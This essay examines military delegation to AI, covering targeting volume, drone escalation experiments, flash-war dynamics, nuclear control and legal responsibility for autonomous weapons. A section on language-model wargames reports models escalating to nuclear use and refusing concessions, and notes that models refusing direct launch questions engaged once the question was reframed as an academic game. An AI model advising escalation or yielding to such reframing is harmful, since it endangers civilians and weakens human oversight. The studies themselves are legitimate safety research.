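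Critics reply that armies use the time they save to attack more. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October that AI lets forces engage an unprecedented number of targets each day, according to UN News' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Israel's former military chief Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 a day. The new rate is 730 times the old one, but this compares peacetime with a short war, when any staff would work faster.

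Both sides can be right, because the number of mistaken strikes depends on how many strikes an army carries out as well as its error rate. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month without software, 4% of them mistaken, and 1,000 a month with it, 2% of them mistaken. Each strike is half as likely to be mistaken, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from 4 a month to 20. To keep it at 4, the army would have to cut the error rate to 0.4%.

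More strikes could still be justified if they shortened the war or replaced something worse, such as shelling a whole district. Feldstein thinks the war in Iran has not supported the belief that speed brings victory, and the fighting continues after nine months. But one war is weak evidence, since nobody can know how it would have gone with fewer strikes.

Better data could answer much of this question. For each strike, an army would need to record who or what first proposed the target, how old the newest evidence was, how long a person spent reviewing the proposal, whether that person changed anything, and what the target turned out to be. Comparing these records with those from earlier campaigns would show whether the time saved by using machines went into checking targets or into listing more of them. The share of proposals that reviewers reject is harder to interpret, because a low rate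 could mean that the software is good or that reviewers approve proposals without reading them.

Airport security gets around that problem with software that inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage to measure how many the screeners catch. An army could do the same in exercises by adding to each list some files it knows are wrong, such as one for a school with an old military label and no warning attached. If reviewers with 63 minutes caught nine in ten of these and reviewers with 7.2 minutes caught three in ten, commanders would know how many more errors reviewers miss at the faster pace before choosing it.

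## Does delegation make war easier to start or harder to contain?

How carefully an army reviews its targets affects who dies in a war already under way. Delegating military decisions to machines may also affect whether a war begins and how far it spreads, both of which depend partly on the enemy. Leaders may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers can die. Machines on both sides may react to each other faster than people can intervene. A government may also mistake a machine's malfunction for a deliberate signal.

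### Sending a machine instead of a crew

Most of the evidence on whether leaders use force more readily concerns drones. In 2016, CNAS, a Washington think tank, ran a survey experiment about sending an aircraft into a disputed area, shooting down another country's aircraft there, and responding to the loss of one's own (CNAS, 2017). The table's first row comes from AFCEA's trade report on the survey, *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, and the other two come from CNAS itself.

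| Share who would support | If the aircraft is a drone | If it has a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Sending it into disputed territory | almost 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down an enemy's | 72% | 45% |
| Shooting down an enemy aircraft after losing their own | 23% | 64% |

People were more willing to send drones and to shoot at them, but much less willing to retaliate for losing one. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of people willing to take each step were the chance that a government would take it. In 100 disputes, governments would send drones 70 times, lose about 50 and retaliate about 12 times. They would send crewed aircraft 38 times, lose 17 and retaliate about 11 times. Drones would therefore lead to about three times as many shootdowns but about the same amount of retaliation. This result is fragile, because AFCEA gives the share willing to shoot at a crewed aircraft as 58%, which would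 raise the number of retaliations for lost crews to about 14.

Military planners respond in much the same way. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) split 28 people with military experience into seven teams planning American operations in a crisis between two invented countries. In the scenario, a missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. Four teams read that the plane was a drone, and three read that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes. None of the drone teams did, preferring steps such as a complaint at the United Nations or a fighter escort for the next flight.

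If three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes with or without a crew, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. Real cases show a similar pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

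Lin-Greenberg extended this work in a 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*. The reviewer Alnajar reports that officers in one of its surveys were five times more likely to shoot down a drone than an equally threatening crewed jet, and sums up the book's thesis as "more but milder conflicts". Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never says whether this would raise or lower overall violence. The objection is fair, since even the rough sum above could come out either way. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg warns of moral hazard, because leaders who see drones as cheap may get into more confrontations.

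All this evidence concerns uncrewed aircraft. The drones in the wargame had pilots on the ground, so a government gets the same political benefit from remote control without delegating any judgement. Delegation also lets it use more machines, because one soldier can supervise several that would otherwise each need a pilot. That could lead to many more incidents, each of them mild. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, but no experiment has tested at what point this would happen.

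### Machines that answer each other

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers that analysts expect from military AI. The term alludes to the US stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' joint report, a fund started a program that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' computers bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those computers traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

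Suppose the lieutenant's street runs across a border, with an armed vehicle at each end. The northern vehicle answers every burst of fire with 0.9 times as many rounds, and the southern vehicle with 1.4 times as many. After each full exchange, the firing has grown by a factor of

0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26,

so after ten exchanges it is ten times as heavy. If each exchange takes five seconds, that takes 50 seconds. If officers have to approve the shots and each exchange takes ten minutes, it takes 100 minutes, which is long enough for somebody to telephone. But if the southern vehicle answered one for one, the factor would be 0.9 and the firing would die out, sooner with fast machines than with slow officers. Speed therefore doesn't create the escalation. It shortens the time people have to notice that the two rules together produce it. The northern army could test its own vehicle for years and find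 it calming.

Even slow automated systems can escalate when nobody is monitoring them. In 2011, one Amazon bookseller's software priced a textbook on the biology of flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival's software charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. The two programs adjusted their prices about once a day, and the book reached $23.7 million.

Some differences between war and trading make a flash war less likely than a flash crash, while others make it more likely. Prices can move in microseconds, but vehicles have to drive, missiles have to fly and guns run out of ammunition. A runaway exchange between ground forces would usually be slower and smaller than one between trading programs. Cyberattacks and missile defence have fewer of these physical limits.

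Markets, however, have an authority that can halt trading. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which buyers came back and prices recovered. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. Two armies have nobody above them to call a pause, an army that pauses alone may lose the fight, and deaths can't be reversed afterwards. Trading programs also interact every working day, so their owners learn how they affect each other, while two countries' weapons may meet for the first time in a crisis. Wiener's warning about machines too fast to correct is more serious in war because neither side can switch off the other's machines.

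RAND tested some of this in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is evidence that this can happen, but one game cannot show how often it would. The people running such games also have to decide how the machines behave, so the result partly reflects what they expected. The players' own behaviour is more informative. They changed how much autonomy their machines had to show resolve, as a government might put its forces on alert.

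### When nobody meant it

NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which follows from something nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act provokes the other side more than intended. The autonomy settings in RAND's game could cause the inadvertent kind. Satellites can detect tanks moving up to a border but not a change in a software setting, so the enemy may miss the signal and learn of the change only when a machine fires without waiting. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially calming ones. If the southern vehicle backs 200 metres down the street, a lieutenant may take it as an offer, while a detector registers only that the vehicle has moved.

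Suppose a software fault makes the southern vehicle fire. The northern commander knows only that it fired. If four out of five such shots are deliberate, the commander has good reason to respond. If machines misfire so often that only half are deliberate, the commander has more reason to wait and ask. Unreliable machines therefore make each shot less provocative but also harder to interpret. A government planning an attack could pass off its opening shots as a malfunction and gain time while the commander waits.

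The effect of a misreading is hard to predict, and it can be hard to establish even afterwards. Iran's government never accepted that the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 by mistake. About two weeks after the shootdown, it agreed to a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Some historians think it did so partly because its leaders believed the United States was entering the war. If they are right, the mistake helped to end the war because it looked like a threat, but no government should count on that happening again, least of all between nuclear powers.

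A deliberate strike can also hit something more sensitive than the attacker realises. A radar that guides air defences may also give warning of nuclear attack, and software that ranks targets by military value will put it near the top. The ranking formula described earlier has no term for civilians or for how the enemy will interpret the strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-planned attacks on nuclear infrastructure could prompt nuclear retaliation, and says that India made such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. However, Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

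### Language models in wargames

An army can also delegate strategic reasoning, by asking a language model what to do next. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model for each country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. It adds that most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear attack. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it was the only model not trained on human feedback.

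The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a US-China crisis scenario to more than 200 national security experts and to models simulating teams of them. The experts and the models agreed on a good deal, but Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then ran a longer test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model that had made the choice was told it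 was an accident.

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Share of a model's 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. King's College London's announcement of the study, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to threats. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model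 chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The other side backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

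*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Each scenario asks for a single decision, and the models gave about 380,000 answers in all. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. Threats to use them were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

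Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn, or about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

To reach 95%, the chance per decision would have to be about 9%. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely. But a model that looks safe when asked once could still be dangerous over a long crisis.

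The rest of the gap may come from how researchers build the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. The players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times, and say they cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of letting players write their own moves. If the goal caused the escalation, the person who writes the instructions exercises much of the judgement, often without realising it.

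Small changes in wording also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching, but all nine engaged when the question was presented as a move in an academic game in which launching always won and the enemy could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In Jensen and colleagues' own benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though the gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

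### What a game can show about a real staff

These games can show a model's tendencies and what triggers them. An army that knows a model becomes more aggressive near a deadline can leave deadlines out of its prompts, or ask the same question with and without one. Repeated runs can also show whether a model's answers are consistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once would see one confident recommendation and not know that the next run might contradict it.

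Simulated games cannot show how often a model's advice would lead to war. No nuclear powers have fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, so there is no record to compare the games with. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to the same questions, so their figures can't show whether the models are more warlike than generals. A model may also be repeating history instead of reasoning about the case it is given. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

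More importantly, none of these experiments includes a commander's staff. In the games, a model's choice takes effect immediately. A real staff would ask the model for options, argue about them, and pass some to the commander, who might reject them all. This process could filter out bad advice, or the staff could defer to the model as they do to other machines. The model could also do harm without recommending anything drastic, for instance by including a nuclear threat in every list of options until such threats seemed routine. An army could test these effects by giving many staffs the same crisis, providing a model's advice to a random subset, and comparing their plans. Lin-Greenberg's design would suit this well, but the test would need far more than seven teams.

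### What Petrov knew

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warnings.

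Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not picked up any missiles. He also described his decision as a fifty-fifty guess.

A machine with his instructions, and no other knowledge, would almost certainly have reported an attack, because the warning met every test the system applied. A machine that weighed probabilities might have done better. Let a be the chance of an American attack on a given night, s the chance that an attack would look like five missiles, and f the chance of a false alarm. Then, to a close approximation,

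chance that the warning is real = as / (as + f).

Suppose a is 1 in 100,000. The answer then depends on the numbers that somebody entered beforehand.

| | Any attack would look like this (s = 1) | Only 1 attack in 100 would (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' confidence: f = 1 in 10 million | 99% | 50% |
| A sceptic's view: f = 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

The same satellite data can support near-certainty that an attack is under way or that the warning is a mistake. Petrov doubted the figures in the top left corner, using what he knew about how nuclear wars would start and how the Soviet Union built its computers. An engineer could have built both kinds of knowledge into a machine, but the people who thought the system highly reliable had no reason to. Even if the probability of an attack is put at 50%, someone still has to decide whether a false report of an attack is worse than a few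 minutes' delay in reporting a real one.

A modern language model's training data would include the idea that a first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. It would also include the story of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of five missiles to be false. That could cause the opposite problem if the model dismissed a real attack because the last small warning was false. An enemy could exploit this by starting with five missiles.

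The Petrov case is weaker evidence for human judgement in general than people often claim. Petrov was trained as an engineer, and he said that his colleagues, professional soldiers used to obeying orders, might have reported an attack. He also had no authority to launch a strike, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also human, but they did not understand how their system could fail as well as Petrov understood his.

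### Who controls nuclear use

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Jensen and colleagues count similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, with North Korea and Israel the exceptions.

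None of these statements is a treaty. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches weapons by itself, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), but had made no formal commitment by November 2026. The Arms Control Association adds that they have no agreed definition of a human in the loop and no way to enforce one. Older agreements are also weakening or expiring. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed text.

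UN News reports that in September the United States proposed a system through which it and China would warn each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes experts' proposals for a hotline and for human control over major cyberattacks. A hotline would help the northern commander find out whether a shot was a malfunction, provided that the answer arrives in time and the commander believes it.

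The promises cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Petrov's task was to judge whether a warning was real. A state could give that task to software, along with drawing up the president's options, and still keep its promise if a person gave the final order. AI is already part of the work that leads up to that order. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to its mission, where it helps to analyse and interpret vast amounts of data.

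## Who answers when a delegated decision does harm?

It is much less clear whom to hold responsible when a machine makes the final choice than when a president orders a nuclear strike. Suppose a captain orders an attack on enemy supply trucks behind a town. A sergeant draws a box on a map, selects the class "military truck" and launches a drone that has no radio link, because the enemy would jam one. Twenty minutes later the drone detects an ambulance built on a truck chassis, with mud over the red cross on its roof, and dives into it. The driver and two patients die.

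Suppose a drone destroys an ambulance that its detector mistook for a truck. Nobody intended to hit an ambulance. The captain had ordered the destruction of trucks, and the sergeant followed the procedure. The manufacturer had warned in the manual that the detector mistakes about one ambulance in 50 for a truck, and the army bought the drone anyway.

### The argument for a gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise. With ordinary products, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and still burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle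 explodes, the maker is.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read like a list of rules, so its makers can only test how it behaves. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour also comes to depend on places and people its makers never saw, and it has to make mistakes to learn. Its makers then can't predict what it will do, and its users can't control it.

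Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies this reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own and without any malfunction. The full argument has five premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
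3. The programmers could not foresee the attack.
4. The commander did not choose it.
5. Nobody can punish the machine.

If all five are true, armies may not use such weapons. Sparrow argues that the least soldiers owe their enemies is that someone be responsible for their deaths, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He compares programmers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that people could take seriously, and a machine that could suffer that way would be a moral person whose own death in battle mattered.

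Sparrow also compares autonomous machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for those choices. An army could simply declare the commanding officer responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the officer. He also thinks it would be unfair to the dead to hold nobody responsible.

The argument applies less easily to the ambulance case than it may seem. Sparrow grants that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The sergeant's drone is much closer to artillery than to the aircraft Sparrow imagines, because it matches shapes to a class that people chose and doesn't learn in flight.

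Matthias's version covers more machines, but he dismisses error rates too quickly. He writes in a footnote that a statistic about many elevators does not rule out an error by one of them, and so does not help settle responsibility. But people regularly answer for risks whose outcome they could not predict. A drunk driver is responsible for hitting a pedestrian even though he didn't know which one would step into the road. Similarly, the sergeant could not have foreseen that this ambulance would be hit, but had a manual that gave the odds of hitting one.

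### Which premise to reject

Most critics argue that the commander did make a relevant choice. Schmitt (2013), an international lawyer replying to a Human Rights Watch report, argues that people remain responsible even if nobody controls a particular attack. In his view, programmers answer for programming a weapon to commit crimes, and whoever launches the weapon answers for using it where it cannot tell civilians from fighters. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks to the military chain of command. The captain would answer for ordering the attack, and the sergeant for the box on the map.

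In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Oimann (2023) objects that some critics answer a different question. Showing that an engineer had a duty to design carefully does not show that anyone is to blame for the harm to this ambulance if everyone did their duty. Oimann also reports a dilemma from the philosopher Michael Robillard, who argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or an institution that people have constructed, and so cannot be the in-between case that Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers needs. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) separates the claim that these weapons are wrong in principle from practical worries such as their spread.

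Other critics accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes a weapon unacceptable. Oimann describes an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that compares weapons with bridges. Engineers must build a bridge to an agreed safety standard, but if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault. An army could similarly set a standard for a weapon, such as no more than one wrongful strike in 1,000. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the people who risk crossing the bridge also benefit from it, while the patients in the ambulance got nothing from the drone. The army that attacked them also set the standard, and if it was too low, somebody would still have to answer for that.

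Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject the link between responsibility and control. They propose that a high-ranking person agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the office. A colonel who signed such an agreement would have a strong reason to demand better tests of the machine. But if the tests were good and the drone hit an ambulance anyway, the army would punish someone who had done nothing wrong, which is close to the unfairness Sparrow described.

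The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* uses the name "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection for the argument that no programmer, commander or machine would be morally responsible. The premise about punishing the machine has attracted fewer challenges. An army can retrain or scrap a drone, but that only prevents a repeat, as scrapping a faulty gun would. *The Combatant's Stance*, an article on criminal law, treats the commander's liability as a far more urgent question than the machine's.

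### What the sergeant knew

The International Criminal Court can convict people of intentionally directing attacks at medical transport that properly displays a protective emblem. Under Article 30 of its founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, a prosecutor normally must prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted those words to require virtual certainty.

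The sergeant meant to launch the drone and destroy a truck. Suppose half of all flights come across an ambulance and the error rate is one in 50. Each launch then has a 1% chance of hitting an ambulance, which is far from a certainty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that prosecutors are unlikely to charge commanders when a weapon kills unforeseeably after losing contact.

Some courts have accepted less than certainty. In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, trying a general who had besieged Sarajevo, held that recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, can be enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but carelessness cannot. On this approach, the launch can itself be the crime. Schmitt takes the same view, writing that an operator who sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime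 of indiscriminate attack, as does a commander who orders it.

| What the sergeant knew | If the court requires intent or near-certainty | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Had added "ambulance" to the target list | Guilty | Guilty |
| A hospital stood inside the box, and ambulances came and went all day | Arguable | Probably guilty |
| The error rate in the manual, but no sign of ambulances nearby | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
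| Nothing about errors, because headquarters had withheld the test results | Not guilty | Not guilty, though whoever withheld them might be |

The risk looks different to a senior officer. If the battalion launches 300 such drones in a month, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one hits an ambulance is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The colonel who approved the programme can be almost certain that one of its drones will hit an ambulance, although no sergeant can be certain about any single launch. A prosecutor might use the colonel's near-certainty as proof of knowledge. The defence would reply that any army that fires enough artillery shells will eventually kill civilians too, and that under the law each attack is judged separately. The defence would probably win at the ICC. But the near-certainty is still a good reason to judge the person who approved the programme by a different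 standard from the person who launched one drone.

Gaps in responsibility also occur when humans make the decisions. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. Investigators found violations of the law of war, and the military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime because it considered the mistake unintentional. Oimann cites several writers who argue that armies already tolerate such gaps. This answers the claim that autonomous weapons create a new problem, but it doesn't make the existing problem acceptable.

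### The captain and the machine

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

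This doctrine applies when a subordinate commits a crime and a superior lets it happen. A drone has no intent, so it cannot commit a war crime, and the captain cannot report it to a prosecutor. If the sergeant was not reckless, no subordinate has committed a crime, and the captain is not liable under this doctrine.

The doctrine still applies to the people around the machine. A captain who knew that the sergeant was sending drones down a hospital road and did nothing could be guilty under it. A captain who ordered those launches might be guilty directly. Lawyers could stretch the word "subordinates" to include machines, but they would then have to explain what crime a machine can commit without a state of mind. It seems simpler to create a separate offence of recklessly deploying a weapon.

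### The state without a guilty soldier

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual has committed a crime. The injured side has to show that the state's forces broke one of its obligations, but a court would not have to decide what anybody intended. If the breach is shown, the state owes compensation. The sergeant and the captain act for their state, and because they launched the drone, what it does is in effect the state's act too.

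It would still have to find a breach. The army's lawyers could say that the mistake was honest and that the sergeant had done everything feasible to check the target. The best reply is that the army chose a weapon that made checking impossible after launch, so it should have done more beforehand. An army that knew about the hospital would find it very hard to defend the box on the map.

Compensation is harder to get, because foreign courts usually cannot hear claims over what a state's forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Relatives of the people killed in Zaporizhzhia can file claims with a register of war damage that the Council of Europe set up in 2023. They don't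 have to identify a guilty soldier, but registering a claim does not make Russia pay it.

### Suing the manufacturer

The ambulance driver's family might prefer to sue the drone's manufacturer, a private company with money to pay damages. The Flight 655 case shows how such a suit can fail. Relatives of some of the passengers sued both the US government and companies that had helped build the AEGIS system. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case. It held that federal law barred claims arising from combat, including those against the companies, even if the crew had fired at the wrong aircraft by mistake.

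American suppliers have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988 in a case about a Marine helicopter. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The drone's manufacturer disclosed its error rate, so it would probably not be liable. This result is partly defensible, because the army then chose to take the risk. But the defence gives the company little reason to reduce an error rate that the customer has already accepted.

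If the company had hidden the error rate, the family would have a stronger case, but it would be harder to prove because the explosion destroys most of the drone, the test results are secret or belong to the company, and the software may have changed several times since delivery. A firm that made only the computer chip could also point out that it sells the same chip to makers of farm machinery.

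### Blame for refusing the machine

Commanders can also do wrong by refusing to use an autonomous machine. Suppose tired pilots, working through jammed video, hit an ambulance in 3% of their attacks, while an autonomous drone does so in 1%. A commander who insists on pilots should then expect two more ambulances to be hit in every 100 attacks. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that a commander who knowingly rejects a more precise machine accepts avoidable harm for the sake of "moral safety", and does not stay innocent by abstaining.

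The law supports a similar conclusion. Schmitt reads the duty to take precautions as forbidding the use of an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm civilians less, be as likely to succeed, and pose no significant extra risk to its operator. By the same reasoning, an army that owns a less harmful autonomous weapon ought to use it where it can.

It is hard to know whether the 1% figure is right. Filler has in mind a machine that is rigorously constrained but "less proven", and in the same chapter accepts that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. These positions are compatible only if commanders have good test results from places like the one where they are fighting. A captain who refuses a drone because nobody has tested it in this town is being careful, but refusing it is much harder to excuse if a year of reliable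 records shows that it does better than the pilots.

### Soldiers as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that armies treat people who work with unpredictable AI like handlers of combat dogs. Nobody can fully explain why a dog does what it does, yet the handler answers for letting it off the leash. The handler earns that responsibility by learning when the dog is likely to go wrong.

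In Wood's scheme, handlers take part while engineers train the system. They see the data and the mistakes, and they try to trick the system. In the field, an officer may order a task, but the handler must judge whether using the machine for it is lawful, and stop the strike if it is not. Afterwards, the handler helps find out what went wrong and has a say in retraining. A sergeant with this background might have tested the detector on muddy ambulances and refused to launch near a hospital.

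Wood accepts that the comparison between AI systems and dogs has limits. A fault in one AI system can spread to every vehicle on the same network, whereas a dog's mistake doesn't usually spread to other dogs. An enemy can also corrupt an AI's training data. Handlers may become too fond of their machines, like the bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

A drone like the sergeant's raises other difficulties. A dog handler can usually call the dog back, and works with the same animal for years. The sergeant cannot recall the drone, launches a new one each time, and may receive new software every month. Feeling familiar with the drone could then be worse than feeling unfamiliar with it, as the Patriot crews' trust in their system suggests. The proposal is most convincing where the army gives handlers everything Wood asks for, including the authority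 to refuse, because giving them only the title mainly settles whom to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

When an autonomous system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

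In a well-known civilian case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so the driver was partly to blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of work.

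The sergeant is in a similar position. Headquarters can say the procedure required a check of the area and the sergeant drew the box. Filler writes that commanders can become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", while senior leaders escape by saying they did not know enough or lacked control. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and nobody went on trial.

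Sparrow worried that there would be nobody to blame, but cases like these suggest that organisations usually find somebody, often too low in the hierarchy. One remedy is to blame each party for what it could have changed. The sergeant could have moved the box, and the captain could have asked for a weapon with a video link. The colonel could have limited the number of launches, and the army could have refused a detector that misidentifies one ambulance in 50. Oimann points out that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so blaming the colonel more doesn't require blaming the sergeant less.

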